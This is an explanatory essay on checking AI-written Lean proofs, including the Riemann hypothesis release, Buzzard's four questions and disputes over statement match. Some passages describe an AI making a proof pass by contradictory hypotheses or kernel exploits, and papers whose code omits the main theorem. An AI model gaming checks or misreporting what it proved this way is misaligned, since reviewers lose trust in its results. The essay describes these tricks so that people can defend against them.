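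A formal proof relative to set theory rules out errors that con-leche's method might have introduced, but the set theory could still be inconsistent. Nobody has found a contradiction in it. Proofs that people read also rest on axioms that nobody can prove consistent without further assumptions, though most need much weaker axioms than the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The possibility of inconsistency is therefore a weak reason to prefer a human reader to a checker.

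### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, eight days before the release of the Riemann hypothesis proof, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any theorem that someone claims to have proved in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
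4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The first question requires human judgment because somebody has to understand both statements. Programs can do most of the work of answering the others. The third and fourth questions are necessary because a file that compiles may still contain a trick like Sonny's.

Comparator, a tool for the third question, takes a challenge file, which contains the statement without a proof, and a solution file, which contains the supposed proof. The user also lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can do to the rest of the computer. It then compares the statements in the two files and has the kernel check an export of the proof. According to its Lean documentation, its guarantee assumes that the sandbox works and that the kernel is correct. If the user adds nanoda,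 a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct. Even this weaker assumption failed for Kumar's Collatz file, because both kernels had faults.

### Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Even the second question can be hard to answer. On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI model had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It was the last theorem to be formalized on a list of a hundred that people had used for twenty years to measure progress in formalization. The work took eleven days. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalize a proof himself.

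Anthropic asked him to examine the code. He recalls on Xena that he tried to compile it in a sandbox, because AI-generated code might in theory delete his files, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The code then compiled. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it had more than 13.4 million lines and took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on that machine. Based on length alone, it should have taken five or six times as long. Buzzard also ran comparator, which accepted the proof. He had already been 99.9 per cent sure the theorem's proof was right, so he learned more about what AI systems can formalize than about Fermat's Last Theorem.

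These checks concern the final theorem and do not show that the code reproduces the published proof. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers it follows. Some intermediate results in the code covered only the special cases the proof needed, and others used different definitions from those in the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error.

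Size may become a more serious obstacle. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of using external kernels will not scale to projects that large. Researchers may then have to choose between waiting for better tools and relying on fewer checks.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) notes that supposed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Experts usually have to find the mistake in a paper, but Alpöge had not published one, so other people began by compiling his code.

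The 17 million lines are split into 175,187 files, called modules, which average just under a hundred lines each. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled them and published his results as they came in. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every module had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. `Main.lean`, the file with the final results, contains five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and another extends it to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

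All five theorems depend only on the axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Sutherland also compared his 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official versions and found them byte-for-byte identical, so nobody had altered a definition in the library to make the theorem easier to prove.

The exported proof is a file of about 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. The table shows the status at 22:05 UTC that evening. Sutherland ran some programs on the export and others on the compiled modules, and he published running times for only two of the programs.

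| Program | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker, which runs the official kernel again | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | accepted the export | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | accepted the export, with 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about 21:55 UTC |
| official kernel, normal and hardened versions | no verdict yet on the export | still running on a single thread |
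| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined the export | no running time |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | could not read the files | not applicable |

(A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor can run alongside others.)

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it defines a reflexive inductive type, which they did not support. They had not found a mistake. A member of a reflexive inductive type can contain a function that produces other members of the same type. For example, a tree with one branch for every natural number has this form. The newest con-leche supports such definitions. Lean4lean first stopped on five modules because their calculations exceeded its limit on the number of steps, and it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

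Con-leche checked about 7,500 declarations a second. Repeating Sutherland's fastest check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most laptops have, but a university department could easily provide it.

At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified that the statement and the proof were correct and that Alpöge's code met all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Comparator and con-leche had separately confirmed that the theorem in the code was Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The official kernel and con-ron, whose results had been missing the evening before, had also accepted the export.

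These checks guard against different failures. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which already had the fix for Kumar's bug and a further safeguard that Lean (2026) had added in August. But that version still had the text-handling flaw that Trail of Bits had exploited, so a clean compilation was not conclusive. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, and it read only the export, which contains no code to run. A random hardware fault is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to produce the same export on dozens of machines.

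The checks are not fully independent, because Claude helped to write the proof, wrote con-leche and assisted Sutherland with his tests. But Bailey wrote nanoda, Carneiro wrote lean4lean, and many other people repeated the compilation. To pass every check, a false proof would have had to exploit a fault in each of these kernels or a contradiction in the logic they share. Such a contradiction is unlikely, because con-leche's consistency proof shows that it would imply one in set theory as well.

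Human reading was a small but necessary part of the check. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which is two lines long and relies on other library definitions, such as the zeta function's. People also knew which axioms the proof used and could read the checkers' reports. Terence Tao took a first look at the argument and found that it drew on large parts of modern number theory. Nobody had read all 17 million lines of the source or the derivations in the 61.6-gigabyte export, and the certification did not require anyone to.

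## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

The checkers established that Alpöge's code proves a statement named `RiemannHypothesis`. They could not establish that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, because a kernel does not check whether a name fits its statement. Someone could give the same name to the statement that 1 + 1 = 2 and prove it in one line. People therefore still have to judge statement match, which is whether the formal statement that was checked agrees with the informal statement its author meant. How much they have to read depends on the statement and its definitions, not on the length of the proof.

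### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives this example on Xena:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Ruling out the case where all three numbers are 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version has to require both a and b to be positive.

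Lean compiles the faulty statement without complaint, since a false statement is still a statement. A sound kernel will reject every attempt to prove it, though, so a mistake that makes a statement too strong tends to come to light. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, because a proof can then succeed. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that an AI system could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem. A short example shows how:

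`theorem rh (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : RiemannHypothesis := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)`

Lean accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that assumes some natural number is below 0. No such number exists, so the assumption is contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof shows only that the Riemann hypothesis holds if some natural number is negative.

Comparator would catch this trick if the user gave it a file with the correct statement. But a person still has to judge whether the statement in that file has the intended meaning, since a program could only compare it with another formal statement.

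### Reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

If the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … The zeta function extends in a unique smooth way to every other complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is about where it equals 0. Mathlib's version has five parts:

| Lean | Meaning | If someone left it out |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, | the statement would not specify what s is |
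| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, | s = 2 would be a counterexample, as its real part is 2 |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, | s = −2 would be a counterexample |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, | the statement would still be equivalent |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. | there would be no conclusion |

The zeta function is 0 at every negative even number. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is not about them. The clause that excludes them uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Using n would also exclude s = 0, but that would not change what the statement means, because ζ(0) = −½.

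Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the clause `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction involves dividing by 1 − s, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which gives ζ(1) the arbitrary value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, he had not excluded s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Because the value is not 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, which can be proved in Lean.

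All this assumes that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, by a standard theorem of complex analysis. Someone who accepts these two facts doesn't need to study how Mathlib constructs the function.

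Alpöge's release also contains three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble ζ but multiply the terms of the sum by repeating coefficients. Two of them concern only zeros with `0 < s.re`, and the strict inequality is essential. For example, the L-function that keeps only the odd terms is

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is 0 at s = 2πik/ln 2 for every whole number k, so its zeros lie about 9.06 apart on the line where the real part is 0. If the author had written ≤ instead of <, the general statement about L-functions would have been false. Artificial Wasteland checks details like this with thirty-two small Lean theorems that use only Mathlib and none of Alpöge's proof.

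The meaning of a formal statement depends on the library it uses as well as on its wording. A shorter version of the proof, released five days after the original, uses a newer Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same but some lower-level ones had changed, and he had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The thirty-two theorems compile with both versions.

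### Statements that need thousands of lines

Mathematicians could read the Riemann hypothesis in Lean so easily because Mathlib already contained everything it needed. Other statements need only a little more. Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI-assisted refutation of it has a companion project, Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, in which readers are meant to audit one file. That file imports only Mathlib, defines the number of such pairs and states the theorem.

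The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem about shapes that polynomial equations define, is much harder to state. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the necessary definitions. These lines don't include a proof of the conjecture, but people would have to understand them to know what the Lean version means.

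Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups presents a similar problem. The file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that belong to none of the infinite families. Most of them are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

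At ten seconds a line, a person could read 5,600 lines in about sixteen hours, compared with 47,000 hours for the Riemann hypothesis proof. A careful check would take longer, because the reader would have to compare each definition with the literature. This check is necessary, but a small group of specialists could realistically do it.

### Papers whose code proves something else

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised a simpler problem. A paper can come with correct Lean code that does not contain the paper's main theorem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and arranged the 722 papers in 372 groups.

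Buzzard estimates that 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, and he separately counts 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of these, or 13 per cent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question from 1960 about whether a number called the multiplicity can decrease when one passes from a ring to certain larger rings. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself, but a reader who assumed from the code that a kernel had checked the proof of Lech's conjecture would be mistaken. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis also does not state the paper's main theorem.

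In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised formalizations of "many of the proofs", not all, and said it would add more. Buzzard suspected that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. He had no reason to think the remaining results would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run those tests systematically on many of them. Lean code does not protect against errors in a theorem that the code omits.

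The checked statement can also differ in scope from the one that was meant. In six papers dated 4 December on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, OpenAI claims that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one of them. One is enough to refute the conjecture, but not to establish the papers' other claims. Similarly, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, whereas most people who mention the problem mean a fluid without one. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore count comparing the Lean statement with the mathematical claim as part of the human review.

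### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The most serious disagreement about what a formalization meant began in August 2026, over a conjecture that Alain Connes had made around 1980. Every group has an algebra called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same one. Connes conjectured that if a countable group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T), no different group has the same algebra (Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*).

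A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements gxg⁻¹. Property (T) restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which generalize ordinary space and may have infinitely many dimensions. Roughly, if the group acts without changing lengths and hardly moves some vectors, it must leave some nonzero vector unmoved.

On 1 August OpenAI announced a disproof, one of ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its model had found the argument and formalized it. Within a day J. L. Nielsen published a critique that called the disproof "invalid", according to the abstract that theHigherGeometer quotes. Nielsen had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of OpenAI's groups met neither condition. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, a Chinese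 news report on the critique, lists three explanations that Nielsen considered:

- The code's definition of property (T) does not match Kazhdan's.
- The code proves a condition for only part of the group but counts it for the whole.
- The group in the code is not the one in OpenAI's written account.

Only a wrong definition could undermine the formal disproof. If the code had proved a condition for only part of the group, a sound kernel would have rejected the step that applied it to the whole group. If the code used a different group from the paper, the paper would need correcting, but any group with the required properties refutes the conjecture. Nielsen also argued that the lemmas about the ICC condition concerned a transformed object, not the original group. If so, the kernel would have rejected the proof unless further steps in the code correctly connected the two.

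Nielsen also wrote two of his objections in Lean, and they compiled. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, his code and OpenAI's cannot prove contradictory things about the same formal groups. So either they are about different groups or conditions, or they do not conflict. Compiling the code did not prevent the dispute and could not settle it, because Lean does not check whether a formal statement expresses what was meant.

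In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique and that other people found an apparent error in its group theory. They also report that the critique's text seemed to be machine-generated and that the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. They took no side on the mathematics, but they read the formal statement and found that it included the ICC condition with its standard definition.

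They had a question about OpenAI's definition of property (T). Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. This restriction appears harmless for a countable group. If such a group had an action that violated property (T) on some enormous Hilbert space, one could take a vector that the group hardly moves and restrict the action to the subspace generated by the vector's images. The violation would remain, and because the group is countable, this subspace would be small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe.

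*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) also proves that the conjecture itself is false, using a different pair of groups. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. AI systems found most of the construction under his guidance, and he then revised and checked it himself.

Zhou also explains why OpenAI's approach works. Each of OpenAI's groups consists of an abelian part, in which the order of addition does not matter, and a second group that acts on it. The algebra depends on the action on a related probability space, but loses some information about addition in the abelian part. With two binary digits, for example, 01 + 01 is 00 without carrying and 10 with carrying. Any pair added to itself gives 00 without carrying, but with carrying it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. OpenAI used this difference on a larger scale. One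 of its groups has elements that return to the identity only after four steps and the other has none, so the groups differ even though their algebras are the same.

The main reason to suspect that OpenAI's disproof resulted from a bad definition was that Connes might have been right. Zhou's paper removes that reason, though it does not audit OpenAI's Lean code.

### A count of proofs and statements

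Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of the August release people would have to read to check what it proved. The proofs of all ten results took 21,581,745 bytes and the statements 56,901, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement for Connes's conjecture was 223 lines long.

But the short statement files contained 218 definitions of their own. The one for Connes's conjecture had 22, including versions of property (T) and the group von Neumann algebra. The file about finding the closest grid point to a given point had 40, including its own definitions of Turing machines and NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A reader would have to compare each definition with the usual meaning of the term. The ratio therefore shows how little text there is to read, but is a poor measure of how hard that text is to check.

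The repository recorded only a review by AI agents. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may still have read the statements, but four weeks later they knew of no specialist who had publicly judged the statement about Connes's conjecture. They conclude that qualified readers are now scarcer than checked proofs. Another of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, drew a much faster public response. Its statement needed only three new definitions, and Thom (2026) recalls in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he explained the main ideas online within days. His earlier work with Gábor Kun played a decisive part in the proof, so he was unusually well placed to understand it.

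### Gaining confidence in a definition

Expert review is the most direct way to check a definition, and it works best with several reviewers. Loeffler knew the zeta function well, but other mathematicians noticed the problem at s = 1. Experts can also overlook a difference for years. The proof behind the formalized Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In 2017 N. Scharf pointed out that c could depend on the packing, though the intended statement had one c for all packings. The weaker bound still implies the Kepler conjecture, because c/r shrinks to 0 as r grows, but a kernel would accept a proof of either version. Errors are common in less careful work. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including false statements and theorems that were true only because they had no content.

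Test theorems can catch mistakes that readers miss. Anyone who tries to prove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 3 will soon find the solutions that contain zeros. For the classification, one could test the definition of M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, by proving that it has 7,920 elements. A different number would expose an error, but the right number would not prove the definition correct, because other groups also have 7,920 elements. The best tests single out one object, as Mathlib's two facts about the zeta function do. People still have to read the tests, which are usually easier to understand than the definition.

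Reuse in a shared library tests a definition many times without extra work. When people prove dozens of familiar theorems from a definition, a serious mistake is likely to make one of the proofs fail. This is a good reason to prefer Mathlib's definitions to new ones where both exist. Reuse is weaker evidence if one AI system wrote both the definition and everything that depends on it, because it may have adapted the later theorems to its own mistake. Reuse also tests only the cases that people use, and few theorems depend on the value of ζ at 1.

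Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the classification is the intended one. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the list's definition of M₁₁ were wrong, the real M₁₁ would probably be missing, so the statement would be false and a sound kernel would have rejected every proof. But a successful proof would not reveal a faulty definition that let in extra groups, because that would make the statement weaker and easier to prove.

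This kind of evidence also depends on people already having good reason to believe the theorem, as they had believed the classification for decades. But a mistake in the definitions could be what makes a surprising disproof possible, which is why Zhou's separate counterexample matters so much for Connes's conjecture. The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture has no proof to support it, and nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. If a machine proves or refutes the statement, mathematicians will first have to rule out a mistake in its 10,000 lines.

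## Whether long machine proofs can be made readable afterwards

Alpöge's proof, as first released, would have taken one person about 24 years to read at ten seconds a line. Five days later, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a version he had rewritten with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. At the same pace, one person could read it in about 211 hours, or a little over five weeks of full-time work.

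Rewriting a proof that nobody can survey may make it surveyable. This cannot always work, because any given formal system for arithmetic or set theory has some theorems whose proofs in that system are all very long.

### Theorems that have only long proofs

A theory is decidable if a program can determine, for every statement in its language, whether that statement is a theorem. The usual axioms for arithmetic and for set theory give undecidable theories, assuming that they are consistent. In an undecidable theory, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof:

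1. Suppose that f is a computable function and that every theorem with n symbols has a derivation with at most f(n) symbols.
2. Given a statement with n symbols, a program could calculate f(n) and write out every string of at most f(n) symbols. There are only finitely many.
3. The program could run a proof checker on each string. The statement would be a theorem if one of the strings were a derivation of it, and otherwise not.
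4. The program would then decide the theory, which is impossible.

For every computable function f, even one that grows as fast as a tower of n twos, there is a theorem whose shortest proof is longer than f(n), where n is the length of the theorem's statement. This is stronger than the obvious fact that infinitely many theorems cannot all have proofs short enough to read in a lifetime. Most of those theorems are themselves too long to read, whereas here the proof is enormous even compared with the statement.

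The argument does not identify any such theorem or show that any of them is short enough to interest people, and it gives no information about the Riemann hypothesis. Once people have one proof of a theorem, a program could in principle find the shortest by trying every shorter string, but the search is hopeless in practice. A hundred pages might contain 300,000 characters, and an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^600,000 strings of that length. People find short proofs by having better ideas, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

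### Boolos's inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an explicit example of an inference that is short in one logic and impossibly long in another. It has five premises. Three describe a function f:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two premises are that 1 has a certain property D, and that if x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

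The function grows very fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

Most people will see that the conclusion follows, because f(5, 5) is a whole number and every whole number has D. They can write this down in a page or two using second-order logic, which can generalize about collections as well as objects. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive collection. Two inductions, one inside the other, show that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things that have D form an inductive collection, so f(5, 5) has D.

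First-order logic cannot generalize about collections in this way. A first-order derivation must work up from 1 using the premise about x and x + 1. Some shortcuts are available, but Boolos showed that the derivation still needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than any person or machine could write out.

The conclusion follows from the same premises in both logics, which is what Zermelo cared about. But whether people can survey the proof depends on the logic, which suggests that they should call a theorem unsurveyable only relative to a system. Lean's logic can also generalize about collections, so the short argument works in Lean. A stronger logic does not remove the general limit, though, because an undecidable system always has theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to survey.

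### How people shorten proofs

The most common way to shorten a proof is to state a lemma and use it repeatedly. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a rule for when this saves space. If a lemma's proof has p steps and the main proof uses the lemma u times, stating it separately makes the whole proof shorter when (u − 1) × p is greater than u + 1. With p = 50 and u = 10, the left side is 450 and the right side is 11. With u = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so stating a lemma that is used only once always makes the proof slightly longer.

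The reductions in length multiply when lemmas rest on other lemmas. If each of thirty lemmas uses the previous one twice, removing them all would produce about a billion copies of the first. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas can always be removed from a first-order derivation, but the result can be enormously longer. Aryal calculates that some proofs in Mathlib would become at least 2³⁰⁰ times as long. He also describes a 1984 example by Boolos, in which a derivation takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

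New definitions shorten a proof by replacing long expressions with short ones, and they can also make a general lemma possible. In Boolos's 1987 inference, most of the shortening comes from the definition of N. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Alpöge regards real difficulty in a proof as a sign that mathematicians do not yet have the right concepts.

Stronger axioms can also shorten proofs, as Gödel pointed out in 1936, but people then have to trust the axioms. In the extreme case, someone who adopts the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line.

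Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, describes a volunteer project that searched Alpöge's code for parts the final theorems never used. Deleting them would have cut the total by at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's rewriting cut the total by 99.56 per cent.

The volunteers also found that the final argument made up only 6.6 per cent of the original, while the rest developed tools for it, including established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. But the final argument alone still ran to more than 1.1 million of the 17.4 million lines, about fifteen times the length of Sernau's whole proof, so he and his colleagues must have shortened the argument itself as well as the background.

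To help readers, Sernau's team released a second edition of the proof with a clearer structure, explanations and a reading guide. At about 300,000 lines, it is four times as long as the compact edition but easier to read.

### Repetition in AI-generated proofs

Aryal also measured how well AI systems use lemmas. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the 524 in OpenAI's library and compared them with Mathlib and two human research projects. For each proof, a program calculated its size without any intermediate claims, then looked for repeated pieces and calculated how much space would be saved by proving each worthwhile piece once. It compared this with the space the author's own claims had saved.

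| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible saving that authors achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that use no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs that are longer with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |

(Automation here means tactics that write long stretches of a derivation by themselves.)

OpenAI's model stated claims that did not shorten its proofs and left in repetition that it could have avoided. Comparing its proofs only with Mathlib's would exaggerate the difference, because reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs before accepting them. The research projects are a fairer comparison, although there are only two, and OpenAI's proofs still do worse than theirs.

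But this kind of waste explains little of the length of machine proofs. By Aryal's figures, even making good use of every repetition would shorten the average OpenAI proof by only about 8 per cent compared with its version without lemmas. He attributes most of the extra length relative to Mathlib to automation. His program also counts only exact repetitions, whereas mathematicians usually state a general lemma and apply it to different cases. The large savings probably come from finding such general statements, which would fit Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

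An intermediate claim may make a proof easier to read even if it makes the proof longer. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once, so they don't save space, but they divide an argument into parts and show the reader where it is going.

### Checking a proof by sampling

Checking a random sample of a long proof, instead of reading all of it, works badly with an ordinary derivation. If one line among 17 million is wrong, someone who reads a thousand random lines has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding it.

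The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in 1992, shows that sampling can work if a program first re-encodes the proof. The test reads a small, fixed number of symbols at random places. It always accepts the encoding of a correct proof. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, the test rejects any supposed encoding with probability at least ½. Any encoding offered for such a statement therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, less than one in a trillion for k = 40.

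The encoding spreads every error over much of the text. For example, two different polynomials of degree 100 or less have the same value at no more than 100 points. If someone lists the values of one at 10,000 points and then switches to another, at least 99 per cent of the list changes, so checking a single value at random will probably reveal the switch. Most of the difficulty in proving the PCP theorem lies in making such a test work for whole proofs, including those someone has deliberately encoded badly.

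Passing the test gives strong evidence that a proof exists but doesn't show how the proof works, because the reader sees only a few scattered symbols, none of which corresponds to a lemma or a step in the argument. Someone who reads a thousand lines of an ordinary proof learns more mathematics, though she gets much less assurance.

The method also needs a machine, because the encoded proof is longer than the original and only a program could write it out and calculate which places to compare. Like Rabin's test for primes, it leaves a small chance of error. Sampling would have saved almost no time on the Riemann hypothesis proof, since con-leche checked the whole proof in a little over three minutes. Sampling may become more useful if people build libraries of a billion lines.

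### Attempts to explain the Riemann hypothesis proof

People began trying to explain Alpöge's proof within hours of its release. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki built a map of it, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the argument into fourteen components and links 107 declarations to the code. Its outline has three stages:

1. Methods from several parts of number theory give an upper bound for certain weighted sums over primes. The sums stay below roughly √x throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
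2. A zero of the zeta function with a real part above ½ would conflict with that bound, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on one side of the line where the real part is ½ with one on the other side. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

Most of the difficulty is in the bound. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, tried to explain the bound in a guide he wrote with three AI systems. The guide grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, but it does not fully prove any of them.

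Alpöge never published a written version of his own. He announced that it ran to more than 250,000 pages but then called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Jay had used the larger number to estimate that Sernau's compact code would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of text. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310.

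| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's code | 17.4 million lines | nothing |
| Sernau's code | 76,000 or 300,000 lines | nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | thirteen hypotheses |
| Rubinstein's outline of Sernau's version | 45 pages | most details |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account, drafted with Claude | 73 pages | some steps, which it lists |

(McBurnett describes the outline and Adriazola's account.)

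On 2 December Holtz (2026) published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which builds on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. It gives a short derivation and a simpler formulation of the remaining estimate, but does not derive the necessary bound from arithmetic. So all the complete versions were in code, and each published explanation relied on something it did not prove. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying in November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

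These efforts took less than two weeks, so it is too early to call the proof permanently opaque. They also cast some doubt on De Millo and Lipton's claim that a proof has almost no use if students cannot learn from it, since people can evidently use AI to build on a proof before they understand it. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, though its result still depended on three published theorems.

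AI systems can also help explain proofs. According to an account that theHigherGeometer quotes, OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and Claude produced a better-written version when someone asked for one. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers learn more from such rewrites.

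### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should give more credit for this kind of work. He divides the solution of a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and bringing the result into the standard theory of its field, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

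AI has made finding and verifying proofs much faster, so he expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. He proposes giving less prestige to proving a result first and more to explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. This would address Thurston's complaint about how mathematicians give credit.

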